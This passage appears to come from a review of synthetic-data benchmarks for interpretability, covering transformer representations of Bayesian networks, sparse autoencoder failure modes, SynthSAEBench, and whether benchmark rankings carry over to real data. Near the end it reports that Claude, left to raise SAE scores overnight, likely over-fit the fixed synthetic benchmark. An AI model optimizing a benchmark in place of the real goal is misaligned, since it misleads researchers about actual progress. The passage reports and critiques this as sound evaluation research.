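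The separation begins in the embeddings, which have about 12 important directions. This matches the number expected if each process had its own part of the embedding, since a process with three possible outputs takes up two dimensions and one with four takes up three. The embeddings of Mohammadpour and Franke's transformers also distinguished the parent from its children.

In the second experiment, the processes form a chain in which the output of each process selects the tables that the next one uses at that step. These tables differ greatly. With one, a Mess3 process keeps its state 70% of the time, and with another it changes state at every step. The hidden states of the processes are now correlated, but the number of dimensions still fell to 10.

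This is the correct solution because every token reveals all five outputs. Given the outputs, the processes are independent of each other, so the exact posterior is a product of five separate posteriors. The dependence that remains between variables given the tokens, rather than their overall correlation, determines whether to expect a shared representation. A researcher can calculate this remaining dependence from the known network.

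### A noisy channel

The third experiment breaks this conditional independence. With probability ε, a noisy channel replaces the token with a different one chosen at random, and the model gets no signal when this happens.

Two fair coins and a single token that names both results illustrate the effect. Let ε be 0.5, and suppose the token reads "heads, heads". The probability that both coins landed heads is 0.5, and the other three combinations have probability 1/6 each. Each coin on its own is heads with probability 2/3, but the product of these probabilities is 0.44 instead of 0.5, so the uncertainty about the channel has made the coins dependent. If we learn that the second coin landed tails, we know that the token was false, and the probability of heads for the first coin drops from 2/3 to 1/2.

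Shai and colleagues trained models at eight noise levels, from ε = 0 to 0.5. In every case, the number of dimensions the models used first fell to about 10 within a few hundred training steps. Models trained with ε up to 0.05 ended close to the result without noise. From 0.1 upward, the models then gradually used more dimensions, which lets them represent the dependence between processes and predict better. Even at the highest noise levels, the final activations looked more like the factored representation than the joint one.

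The noise level ε is an imperfect measure of the departure from conditional independence. In the coin example, the mutual information between the coins given the token is 0.08 bits at ε = 0.1, 0.09 at 0.2 and only 0.04 at 0.5, because a token that is often false gives little information about either coin. Noise also weakens the link between tokens and hidden states. At ε = 0.5, the output contained in a token matches the true state of a Mess3 process with probability 0.47 instead of 0.6. The experiment therefore changes both the strength of this link and the dependence between variables. Shai and colleagues define a better measure of dependence, the total correlation of the exact posterior, but they label these results by ε.

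They conclude that transformers are biased toward factored representations, even when these make predictions worse. The order of events is clear, but it may have a simpler explanation. Training reduces errors step by step, and learning each process's own posterior presumably improves predictions much more than learning how the posteriors are correlated. A model would then learn the separate posteriors first, even without a preference for them.

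The result of an interpretability method depends on when in training the researcher applies it. After a few hundred steps at ε = 0.3, she would find about ten dimensions and might conclude that the model treats the processes as independent, which would no longer be true at the end of training. She could notice the problem by comparing the model's loss with that of the exact posterior, because a model that ignores the dependence cannot reach the lowest possible loss. The 95% threshold could also lead her to miss the dependence, since a dependence that matters for prediction can account for little of the variance.

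The effect is less sharp in other architectures. A simple recurrent network, which reads the sequence one token at a time, needed 10 directions when it was 32 dimensions wide but about 16 when it was 64 wide.

### Processes that influence each other

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) uses two processes that influence each other, whereas influence in the chain runs in only one direction. Each process, which the paper calls an agent, takes the other's latest output as input, and this input selects the table for its next step. A Bayesian network cannot contain cycles, but it can represent this feedback if each time step has its own variables, because the first agent's output affects the second agent's next output, which affects the first agent one step later.

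If the model sees both agents' outputs, the exact posterior again splits into one part per agent, provided that they start out independent. In the main experiment, one agent is a Mess3 process and the other has two states and two outputs. The joint posterior takes 11 dimensions and the factored one takes 5. (The second agent's part includes its latest output, which the first agent has yet to receive.)

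By the end of training, linear probes recovered both agents' posteriors with an R² of at least 0.992. But when Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the agents' roles, probes reached at least 0.83 before the transformer had learned anything, so training accounts for only part of the final R². As in the running example, much of the posterior can be computed from the stored tokens. Training still reduced the probes' remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280.

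They then tested whether the model uses these posteriors. They took the posterior of one agent from a different sequence, wrote it into the final layer's activations and left the other agent's posterior alone. The known processes give the exact prediction for this new combination, which served as the target. The score is

share of the gap closed = 1 − D(edited)/D(unedited)

where D is the KL divergence between the model's output and the target. It is 1 for a perfect edit and 0 for one that achieves nothing. It can also be negative, if the edit makes the output worse.

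| Agents, in order of action | Agent whose posterior was changed | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 and fractal2 | either | about 98% |
| Mess3 and sns | Mess3 | 74% |
| Mess3 and sns | sns | 90% |
| sns and Mess3 | sns | 69% |
| sns and Mess3 | Mess3 | −41% |

Fractal2 and sns are both two-state processes. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why the edits fail when sns is involved. In the worst case, editing the posterior of Mess3 also disturbed that of sns. Removing the part of the edit that overlapped with the other agent's encoding raised the score from −41% to 14%, which is still poor.

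The researchers also found that the direction a probe uses to read a variable can be a bad direction for changing it. Some probes relied on low-variance directions that correlated with the posterior but hardly affected the output. The edits worked only after the researchers fitted the activations as a function of the posteriors instead of inverting the probes.

Partial edits support the claim that the model uses the posterior as a quantity. When the researchers moved a posterior only part of the way to its new value, the output moved to the matching intermediate prediction. The edits also show that the output depends on the two posteriors separately. But they were all made after the last attention layer, where little remains except the conversion to token probabilities. Testing whether the earlier layers also update the posteriors separately would require edits earlier in the model.

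### More agents and fewer observations

To test how the representation grows, Ehrlich and colleagues arranged two to five Mess3 agents in a ring, each passing its output to the next. A factored representation takes up to 8 dimensions per agent, while a joint one takes up to 9^N − 1 for N agents. For three agents, the limits are 24 and 728. In practice the difference is smaller, because 95% of the variance in the exact joint posteriors lies in only 19 directions for three agents, 52 for four and 124 for five. For three or more agents, the transformers' activations needed the same number of directions as the factored posteriors, give or take one.

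One experiment varies the number of parts and keeps the agents' tables fixed. Another keeps both fixed and hides some of the outputs. In it, two agents with five states each exchange symbols, and the model receives the outputs of either both agents or only one.

Hiding the agents' outputs breaks the factoring because the agents influence each other through the outputs, as A influences B through M in a chain. A model that can't see the outputs therefore has to keep track of more.

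| What the model sees | Directions for the exact posterior | Directions in the trained models, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents' outputs | 8 | 16 | 10–21 |
| First agent's symbols hidden | about 22 | 27 | 23–34 |
| Second agent's symbols hidden | about 22 | 28 | 12–42 |

The averages are over five random versions of the agents. In all ten comparisons within a version, the model with the hidden outputs used 2 to 21 more directions. The effect is visible when the directions must account for 95% or 99% of the variance, but not at 80%. The models with full observation also used twice as many directions as the exact posterior requires, so the count is only a rough measure of what they represent.

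All three conditions used the same tables, so the strength of every link was the same. A researcher who scored a method by whether it found two separate agents would count it as succeeding in the first condition and failing in the others, even though it might have described all three models correctly. The ground truth should therefore come from the exact posterior given the observed tokens, not from the graph alone.

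Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process of two sequences can be written as two agents in feedback, so even a successful separation does not show that the agents are the true parts of the process. These descriptions range from compact to enormous, and one process can have several. It is not yet known which of them a transformer would adopt.

### Removing dependence level by level

Garnier-Brun and colleagues vary the distance over which variables depend on each other. Their data come from the tree mentioned earlier, in which any pair of children has only one possible parent. The tree has four levels of branching and 16 leaves. The model receives only the leaves, each of which is one of four symbols.

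A number k from 0 to 4 sets how much of the tree's structure is removed. The variables at level k are drawn independently given the root, instead of in pairs from their parents, and the levels below are generated as usual. At k = 0 the tree keeps its full structure. At k = 2 the leaves form four blocks of four that are independent of each other given the root. At k = 4 all 16 leaves are independent given the root.

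The independent draws use the same probabilities given the root as in the complete tree, so each leaf is exactly as informative about the root as before, and only the dependence among the leaves changes. This is a cleaner intervention than adding noise, which also weakens the links.

For each k, an exact algorithm called belief propagation computes the probability of any missing symbol by passing probabilities up and down the tree. This gives five reference predictions, one for each amount of structure. The researchers trained a transformer on complete trees to fill in a masked leaf and compared its predictions with all five. Early in training, its predictions were closest to those of the algorithm that uses only each leaf's relation to the root. They then matched the algorithms that include dependence within pairs, within blocks of four, within blocks of eight and finally across the whole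 tree.

The model thus learns short-range dependence first, probably because correlations shrink with distance in the tree, so long-range ones take more data to detect. The transition also appeared when a transformer trained on complete trees to predict the root was tested on data without the long-range dependence. Its predictions first improved and then got worse, because it had begun to rely on dependence that the test data lacked.

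As with the noisy channel, a method applied halfway through training would find only part of the structure. In both experiments, the separate processes or small blocks appear first, followed by the dependence that connects them.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained one model for each k, then probed each model on complete trees for the hidden variables above each leaf. The model trained at k = 2 encoded the variables one and two levels above the leaves but not the higher ones. The model trained at k = 3 encoded only the variables one level above. In every case, the probes stopped working at the level where the researchers had removed the dependence.

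This is good evidence that the probes measure what the models learned. The test data contained the complete structure each time, and the probes had the same form and number of labelled examples. If the probes had computed the hidden variables themselves from stored tokens, they should have done about equally well on every model. A probe applied to a single token's vector can recover a distant ancestor only if attention has already combined information from the whole block.

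The attention maps show the same limits. At k = 4 they were nearly uniform, and at smaller k they contained blocks roughly the size of the remaining dependent groups. But the positions of the leaves are fixed, so Mohammadpour and Franke's objection to such designs also applies here.

More dependence did not always require more data. When the task was to predict the root, models at intermediate k needed notably more examples than those trained on complete trees. A complete tree determines its root exactly, so a model can be right every time without accurate probabilities. With part of the dependence removed, the leaves no longer fully determine the root, and a model has to weigh the evidence correctly to reach the best possible accuracy. Models needed few examples at k = 4, because they can then simply multiply the evidence from the leaves.

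### How a narrow autoencoder mixes correlated features

Correlation can distort a sparse autoencoder's results even if the model it examines has learned everything perfectly. The simplest case has two features and an autoencoder that can represent only one.

Suppose a model represents feature A by a direction a and feature B by a direction b at right angles to it. Each direction is added to the activations when its feature is present. The autoencoder has a single latent unit, which is on exactly when A is present, so it detects A perfectly. Its reconstruction consists of a constant vector plus, if the unit is on, the unit's own direction. Training chooses these two vectors to minimize the squared error, and the best reconstruction in each case is the average of the activations. Subtracting the average without A from the average with A gives the unit's direction:

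direction = a + [P(B | A present) − P(B | A absent)] × b

The factor in brackets is zero if the features are independent, and the unit then has the correct direction. If they are dependent, the unit's direction also includes part of B, because this reduces the reconstruction error. When A makes B less likely, the factor is negative and the unit subtracts part of B. Chanin and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it feature hedging.

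The factor also equals the difference between the two entries in B's probability table. In the running example, this difference is 2p − 1. Coupling strength has the following effect when X is feature A and Y1 is feature B.

| p | Share of b mixed in | Cosine similarity with a | Squared error on B, pure direction | Squared error on B, mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
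| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Making the features rare does not help. The share is 0.795 with the asymmetric table from the discussion of sparse data, where the child is + with probability 0.8 or 0.005.

The usual score for matching features would miss this problem, because the unit is on exactly when A is present and so correlates perfectly with A. The error is in the direction the unit writes to, so using the unit to increase A in the model would also increase B. If the network and the feature directions are known, a researcher can check both when the unit is on and which direction it writes to.

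A second unit removes this incentive, because the autoencoder can then reconstruct both features exactly from pure directions. But if the features nearly always occur together, the sparsity penalty creates another incentive to combine them. A common penalty is the sum of the units' activations, with each direction scaled to length 1. When A and B are both present, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if they have separate units, but √2 (about 1.41) if a single unit represents the combination. At high enough coupling, the lower penalty outweighs the errors on the few samples where the features differ.

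### Other reasons for a bad autoencoder

Before blaming correlation for a poor result, a researcher has to rule out the autoencoder's settings as the cause. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava et al., 2024) did not vary dependence, yet its results differed greatly. The researchers trained small transformers on three artificial languages, each with a known grammar that expands symbols at random according to fixed rules. They then replaced the transformers' activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how often the transformers still produced valid text.

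The next table shows results for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of active units, averaged over several sizes.

| Language | Valid text, no normalization | Valid text, input and reconstruction normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Matched brackets | 49% | 0.06% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.9% | 0% |
| Simple English | 92% | 0.4% |

When the penalty was applied to the sum of activations instead, the same three languages gave 0.01%, 33% and 0.3% without normalization. An experiment on correlation therefore has to keep these choices fixed or repeat the comparison under several of them.

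The autoencoders found interpretable features. One unit was active exactly when an arithmetic expression needed one more part to be complete. But when Menon and colleagues set this unit to its highest value, zero or its lowest value, the transformer added the same number of parts as before. Changing a unit for adjectives had no visible effect on the text either. Perhaps other units carried the same information, or the transformer did not use it in this form. Either way, each unit's high correlation with a true variable was misleading about what the unit does.

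### Separate latents for dependent factors

Researchers working on images met a version of this problem before sparse autoencoders became popular. They wanted "disentangled" models, in which each latent unit corresponds to one factor of the image, such as an object's shape or size. According to Menon and colleagues' summary of 2021 work by Träuble and colleagues, a perfectly disentangled model fits correlated data less well than an entangled one, so ordinary training alone will not find it.

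In the running example, suppose a model generates each of the two children from its own independent latent. It then gives every combination of values the same probability, and its loss in fit is the mutual information between the children.

| p | Loss in fit from independent latents, in bits per sample |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 |

The pressure to entangle the factors is thus negligible for weak links and strong for near-copies.

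This result is compatible with the chain experiment of Shai and colleagues, where transformers represented correlated processes separately. The image model assumes that the factors are independent before any data is observed, which is false when they are correlated. The transformer only needs the processes to be independent given the tokens, and in the chain they are.

One remedy from that period uses pairs of related samples, such as neighbouring frames of a video, in which most factors stay the same. Menon and colleagues adapted it to text by treating tokens from the same sequence as related, and in their preliminary tests the resulting units often affected the transformer's output. With a known network, the researcher can make better pairs by keeping X and Y1 fixed and resampling only Y2. Labels help less when the factors are near-copies, because few samples distinguish them. At p = 0.99,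 the children differ in 2% of samples, so a set of 100 random labelled samples contains about two in which they differ.

### Weak links and near-copies in the experiments

The calculations for the running example predicted that recovery would fail both for very weak links and for near-copies. The best evidence on weak links comes from experiments by Garnier-Brun and colleagues. When they removed dependence from the training data, the models did not represent the corresponding variables, and the probes correctly failed to find them. But this tests only zero dependence, so it does not show how weak a link has to be before a model stops representing it, or whether the change is gradual. The noise used by Shai and colleagues weakens links by degrees, but it also makes the processes dependent.

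XAI-Bench, the one broad test of near-copies, evaluated feature attributions at correlations up to 0.99. For two children in the running example, a correlation of 0.99 would mean a p of about 0.997. Attributions became less faithful at that correlation, although part of the decline may be due to the score used to measure faithfulness.

Nothing comparable exists for the internal representations of transformers, so near-copies are the less tested of the two failures in that area. Mohammadpour and Franke's three networks stop at p = 0.9, where the predictions for X and Y2 agreed best and the embeddings of + and − were furthest apart. That trend can't be assumed to continue to p = 0.99, because the second child adds less information about X as p approaches 1, so combining the children helps a model less.

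A small experiment is missing, in which a researcher could train the same transformer at p = 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 and probe it for X only on samples in which the children differ. These samples make up 9.5%, 2% and 0.2% of the data, but the researcher can generate as many as needed for testing. If the network has three children and only two agree, the exact posterior favours the majority value, while a direction that copies the first child would be wrong whenever that child disagrees with the other two.

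## Synthetic networks compared with natural data

A researcher who wrote the network herself can generate more samples in which two variables that are near-copies of each other differ. She also has the exact posterior for every sample, and she can change one probability table without changing the rest of the network. With natural text or photographs, she has to take the data as they are, and many of their properties vary together.

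Scores on known data also vary less from run to run. In his audit of sparse autoencoder benchmarks, Chanin trained four slightly different autoencoders on activations of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, using three random seeds for each. He scored them with the tests from *SAEBench* (2025), the most widely used benchmark for autoencoders on language models. Only seven of the 34 scores reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those measured only reconstruction. On several of the others, a different design scored best with each seed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that with artificial activations, the spread between seeds was mostly too small to see in their plots.

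Known features also make it possible to test the scores used to evaluate autoencoders. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the true features of an artificial dataset, which he could not have done for a language model, and applied SAEBench's score for removing spurious correlations. The perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones.

However, most of the networks in such tests are tiny. The running example has three variables, each of which is + half the time, and Hailfinder, the largest published network that De Felice and colleagues used, has 56. A language model presumably represents many thousands of concepts. Most of them are rare, and many are special cases of others, as "golden retriever" is of "dog" and "dog" is of "animal".

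In natural data, an important variable may be one that nobody has thought of. A larger synthetic network would not reproduce this problem, because the researcher would still know every confounder in it, even those she hides from the model.

### Sixteen thousand features

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that uses artificial activations, supplies the missing scale. It generates each activation vector in four steps.

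1. Draw a number for each of 16,384 features from a normal distribution with slight correlations. A feature is switched on if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make a few features common (up to 40% of samples) and most of them rare (down to 0.05%).
2. Apply the hierarchy. It covers 10,880 of the features, in 128 trees where each parent has four children and there are three levels below the root. A feature is switched off if its parent is off. If several siblings are on, only one of them, chosen at random, stays on.
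3. Draw a strength for each active feature. A child's strength also depends on its parent's.
4. Multiply each feature's strength by its direction, a fixed vector of 768 numbers, and add up the results.

About 34 features are active in an average sample. The autoencoder receives only the sum.

Without the correlations from the first step, each tree would be close to a tree-shaped Bayesian network in which a child's probability is zero whenever its parent is off. The rule about siblings does not quite fit this structure, because it makes siblings dependent even when their parent is known. We can fix the mismatch by replacing each group of four siblings with one variable that has five values, one for each sibling and one for "none".

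The correlations come from 25 hidden common causes, each with an arrow to every feature, so many paths connect any two features and the network is not a tree. The correlations are weak. The settings Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give imply a typical correlation of about 0.05 between two features' numbers, compared with 0.36 between the children in the running example at p = 0.8.

They also varied the strength of the correlations. As the correlations grew, autoencoders generally reconstructed the activations slightly better but detected features slightly worse. The benchmark's formulas shrink all the links once any feature depends too heavily on the common causes. With this many features, the typical correlation can't rise much above 0.08, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of strong correlation. The benchmark's strong dependence is in its trees, where an active child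 guarantees an active parent.

### Scores and familiar behaviours

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training autoencoders with 4,096 units, a quarter of the number of features, because autoencoders for language models presumably also have too few units. They use three main scores.

- **Explained variance** measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations.
- **MCC** pairs units with true features one to one and takes the average cosine similarity of their directions.
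- **F1** measures whether a unit is on at the right times. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the unit is on) with recall (how often the unit is on when the feature is present).

Matryoshka autoencoders had the best F1 of the autoencoders, about 0.88. They train the first few units to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group, and so on, so that general features end up in the early units. Logistic regression trained on the true labels reached 0.97, so the activations contain information that the autoencoders did not extract.

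The benchmark reproduces several results from autoencoders trained on language models:

- Matryoshka autoencoders detect concepts well, although they reconstruct poorly.
- Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose units one at a time to explain whatever the earlier ones left over, reconstruct well but detect concepts poorly.
- Supervised probes detect concepts better than any autoencoder.
- Allowing more active units raises recall and lowers precision.
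- BatchTopK and JumpReLU, two popular designs, perform almost equally well.

The agreement is encouraging because nobody programmed these results into the benchmark directly. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the results in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

The matching pursuit result may arise because these autoencoders exploit accidental overlaps between feature directions. The benchmark's 16,384 directions can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, so each overlaps slightly with many others. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased this overlap by reducing the number of dimensions, matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features worse.

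### Is the benchmark really the easy case?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Sparse autoencoders are designed for features that are directions in the activations, and every feature in the benchmark is constructed that way. They argue that an architecture that fails even under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real model.

The argument holds only if real models are at least as hard in every respect that matters, and the paper's figures suggest they may not be. The average feature in SynthSAEBench has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the feature most like it. In a model with 6,000 dimensions, this overlap would stay below 0.1 even with ten trillion randomly placed features. The benchmark is therefore harder than a large language model in this respect, and an autoencoder that fails on it because of overlap might do better on the large model.

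Matching pursuit autoencoders are a good test case because overlap between features hurts them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) summarizes experiments by Sun and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, in which these autoencoders again reconstructed well but scored worse than ordinary ones on probing tasks. The benchmark result therefore held for this model. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had estimated that the overlap in their benchmark matches what a billion features would cause in a model of about this size, so it is less clear that the result holds for much larger models.

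Rankings of methods can also depend on settings that nobody knows for real models. The standard autoencoder does poorly in the main test but had the best MCC when the strength of each feature varied a lot between samples.

Passing a synthetic benchmark is weak evidence that a method works on language models. Recovering every feature in SynthSAEBench shows only that the method works when features are directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts in language models may not be directions, and they recommend validating promising designs on language models.

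They also conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders rather than the assumption that features are directions, since autoencoders fail even when that assumption holds. The results do show that current autoencoders have faults of their own, but the conclusion goes too far because the assumption could also be wrong for real models.

### Clusters at every scale

SynthSAEBench imitates a model's activations. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) argue that artificial data should instead start from the structure of natural data, since that is what a model learns from. They think the usual artificial datasets lack a hierarchy that repeats at many scales, and they take one from percolation theory, a branch of physics.

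If each site in a grid with a very large number of dimensions is occupied at random with the same small probability, neighbouring occupied sites form clusters. At one critical probability, clusters of all sizes occur, and a cluster ten times as large is about 300 times as rare. Each cluster is a tree, and any part of it is statistically similar to the whole.

The occupied sites are the data points. To create the latent variables, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson start with every point as its own cluster and then restore the connections in random order. Whenever two clusters merge, all their points receive a new shared latent variable. Suppose points 1 and 2 merge first, and point 3 joins them later. With u for the latent shared by all three, v for the one shared by points 1 and 2, and w1, w2 and w3 for the points' own latents, the values a model has to predict are

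y1 = (u + v + w1)/√3
y2 = (u + v + w2)/√3
y3 = (u + w3)/√2

Each latent is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Points 1 and 2 share two latents, so their values have a correlation of 2/3, and each has a correlation of 0.41 with point 3.

This is a hierarchy of data points, whereas a Bayesian network like the running example relates the variables within each sample. The hierarchy's latents also keep their values for the whole dataset instead of being redrawn for every row.

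Simulating such a grid directly is infeasible. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson found an equivalent procedure that generates the tree and its latents together, in time almost proportional to the number of points. It places the points of a cluster in a random circle and repeatedly connects a random point to a random point in the next block of the circle.

Small feed-forward networks trained on a single large cluster and on a mixture of clusters explained 94% and 88% of the variance of the target, respectively. Linear probes recovered the latents more accurately from the networks' activations than from the raw input. The improvement was smaller for latents shared by many points, perhaps because these are already easy to recover from a point's position.

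The probes performed about equally well at every layer, so there was no sign that the networks build up the hierarchy step by step. The good predictions also do not show that a network uses the latents, because copying the value of the nearest data point, which involves no latents, explained 94% and 86%.

The experiment also leaves out the long tail of rare categories, which is much of what makes the data natural. To have enough points for training, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson dropped all clusters with fewer than 500 points from the mixture. Under the power law, only about one cluster in 8,000 reaches that size. They also did not test sparse autoencoders, and they leave to future work whether the data cause the faults known from language models, such as a general feature splitting into several narrow ones.

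### Variances that reveal the order of variables

A synthetic benchmark can also be too easy, because the procedure that generates the data may leave a clue to the answer. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found such a clue in data commonly used to test algorithms that reconstruct causal graphs.

Take a chain A → B → C in which each variable is the previous one plus independent noise with variance 1:

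A = noise
B = A + noise
C = B + noise

In the chain A → B → C, the variances are 1, 2 and 3 because each step adds noise. Sorting the variables by variance therefore gives their order without any causal reasoning, and regressing each variable on the earlier ones then finds the arrows. But the reversed chain C → B → A could have produced the same distribution, with suitable weights and noise. Sorting works only because the researcher gave every variable the same amount of noise.

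Reisach and colleagues showed that variance tends to increase along the arrows in randomly generated networks where each variable is a function of its parents plus noise. For commonly used settings, a simple baseline that exploits this pattern matched several algorithms that had seemed remarkably good. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, the same algorithms failed to find the true graph or even an equivalent one. In real data, a variable's variance can depend on its units, such as metres or centimetres, so the baseline may not work there.

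Rescaling the finished data doesn't remove every trace, as the example shows.

| | Variances of A, B, C | Correlation of A and B | Correlation of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1, 2, 3 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Rescaled after sampling | 1, 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Rescaled during sampling | 1, 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

After rescaling, the correlations still grow along the chain, so a method could infer the direction from them. Reisach and colleagues warn of this kind of pattern. A later remedy is to rescale each variable right after drawing it, before computing its children. In this chain, that makes the two correlations equal.

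Binary networks with random tables have a similar weakness. A binary variable that is + with probability z has variance z(1 − z), which is highest at z = 0.5. Random tables tend to move z toward 0.5 along the graph, so the average variance rises. If all table entries are uniform between 0 and 1, the average variance in a chain is 0.167 for the first variable, 0.194 for the second and 0.199 for the third. The running example avoids this problem because all three of its variables have variance 0.25.

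An easy safeguard is to score a baseline that only sorts the variables by variance. If the baseline does about as well as the method under test, the method's score isn't evidence that it found the structure.

### Autoencoders designed by Claude

A benchmark can also lose its value when people or AI systems optimize for it. Soon after the release of SynthSAEBench, Chanin told Claude, Anthropic's language model, to improve the autoencoders' scores and left it running overnight. He reports in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* that the best F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 by morning and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from him. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

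Some of the improvements came from Chanin's code or hints, such as starting with more active units and gradually reducing the number. The one that surprised him most came from Claude, which adapted a method from a 2010 paper. The encoder makes a first estimate of the active units and computes the part of the activations they don't explain. It then processes this remainder in the same way, adds 30% of the result to the first estimate and chooses the active units again.

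One such correction worked best. With more than three corrections, or with a learned weight instead of the 30%, the autoencoders tended to reconstruct more of the variance but track the true features less well. A researcher without the true features could easily have mistaken the better reconstruction for progress.

Bussmann, who had introduced Matryoshka autoencoders with colleagues, ran a similar experiment, and his Claude agents reached an F1 of 0.989 using a different method. It switched off about a third of the active units, those that contributed little to the reconstruction.

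Chanin suspects that much of Claude's success comes from over-fitting to this particular artificial model. Every experiment used the same 16,384 features with the same trees, frequencies and overlap, so a method could be tuned to those settings even with unlimited samples. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the rise from 0.88 to 0.97, because the spread between seeds is so small. Chanin planned to build a set of artificial models with different properties, which would be a better test.

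His later audit shows how much such variation can matter. The benchmark score for removing spurious correlations had a rank correlation of 0.90 with MCC on one version of the artificial model and −0.10 on another. (He used a single seed for each variant, so part of this difference may be noise.)

In the first tests on language models, Claude's encoder seemed to break with the 30% correction, and Chanin could not distinguish any effect of smaller corrections from noise. He estimated that properly evaluating one change could cost more than $1,000 in computing, whereas training an autoencoder on SynthSAEBench takes about 20 minutes on one GPU.

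Related methods have since produced similar results. In the experiments summarized in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, additional correction steps improved the reconstruction of language-model activations but barely changed the probing scores of BatchTopK autoencoders. These experiments did not test Claude's encoder, and there seems to be no published evaluation of the complete design on a language model.

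### Between artificial and natural data

Researchers can also combine a known structure with something taken from the real world.

One option is a published network whose probability tables come from real measurements. The strength of each link is then realistic, but the graph still limits which dependences can exist. Suppose that in real data X is + half the time and its children, Y1 and Y2, each agree with it 80% of the time, but the children also influence each other, so that both are + in 40% of cases. In samples from the graph Y1 ← X → Y2 fitted to these data, both children will be + in only 34% of cases. The samples lack the direct influence between the children, so they don't test whether a method can handle this difficulty in the real data.

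Text generated from a causal model, as in LIBERTy, has natural wording, but the language model that writes it may add associations that are not in the causal model.

A third option is a physical system simple enough that its causal relationships are known. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two such systems, a computer-controlled wind tunnel and a computer-controlled light tunnel, which they call Causal Chambers. In the light tunnel, a researcher can set the brightness and colour of a lamp and rotate two polarizing filters, while sensors and a camera record the light. In theory, the light passing through both filters is proportional to cos² of the angle between them, so turning one filter 60° from parallel reduces the light to a quarter.

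The devices have real sensor noise and imperfect parts, and the researcher can intervene on the inputs as often as she likes. But she knows the network's arrows better than its probabilities. Without an exact table for a sensor's noise, she can't calculate an exact posterior and has to estimate it from repeated measurements. The devices also have far fewer variables than a text, so they don't add much scale.

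### Do rankings carry over?

For sparse autoencoders, the best evidence that synthetic results carry over to language models is that SynthSAEBench and language models agree on broad differences between designs. The evidence is much weaker for small differences, partly because the tests on language models don't agree with one another. When Chanin compared very different autoencoders, the rankings from different scores had an average correlation of 0.44. For similar autoencoders the average was 0.08, so the rankings were almost unrelated.

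The same problem affects evaluations of new designs. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces an autoencoder that beat the available baselines on SAEBench's probing tasks but was only marginally better on another collection of 113 datasets. Both benchmarks use natural data. If a ranking from artificial data disagreed with one of them, it would be unclear which was wrong.

Other fields can measure performance on real data more directly, and their results vary. *SPBench* (2026) compares methods for cleaning up seismic recordings, training and testing each method on artificial data and separately on field data. The two rankings put about 87% of pairs of methods in the same order for removing random noise, 75% for filling in missing recordings and 69% for removing surface waves. Guessing would give 50%. For filling in missing recordings, none of the three best methods on artificial data was among the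 three best on field data.

In a more favourable case, *Synthics* (2026) uses artificial datasets that imitate physics problems to choose the settings of machine-learning models. The ranking of settings on these datasets closely matched the ranking on real data. Data from random trees gave a weaker match, and pure noise gave none. How well a ranking transfers to real data therefore seems to depend on the task and on how closely the generator imitates that data.

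In one discouraging example for explanations of text models, editing a text with a language model beat matching on restaurant reviews but lost to it on LIBERTy. The two benchmarks define the correct counterfactual differently, so the reversal is not due only to artificial data.

No study seems to have ranked the same probes, feature attributions or concept-based models both on samples from known Bayesian networks and on natural data. De Felice and colleagues tested their concept-based model on Bayesian networks and on photographs of faces. They could compare accuracy in both settings, but they could count wrong arrows only for the networks, because the photographs have no known graph.
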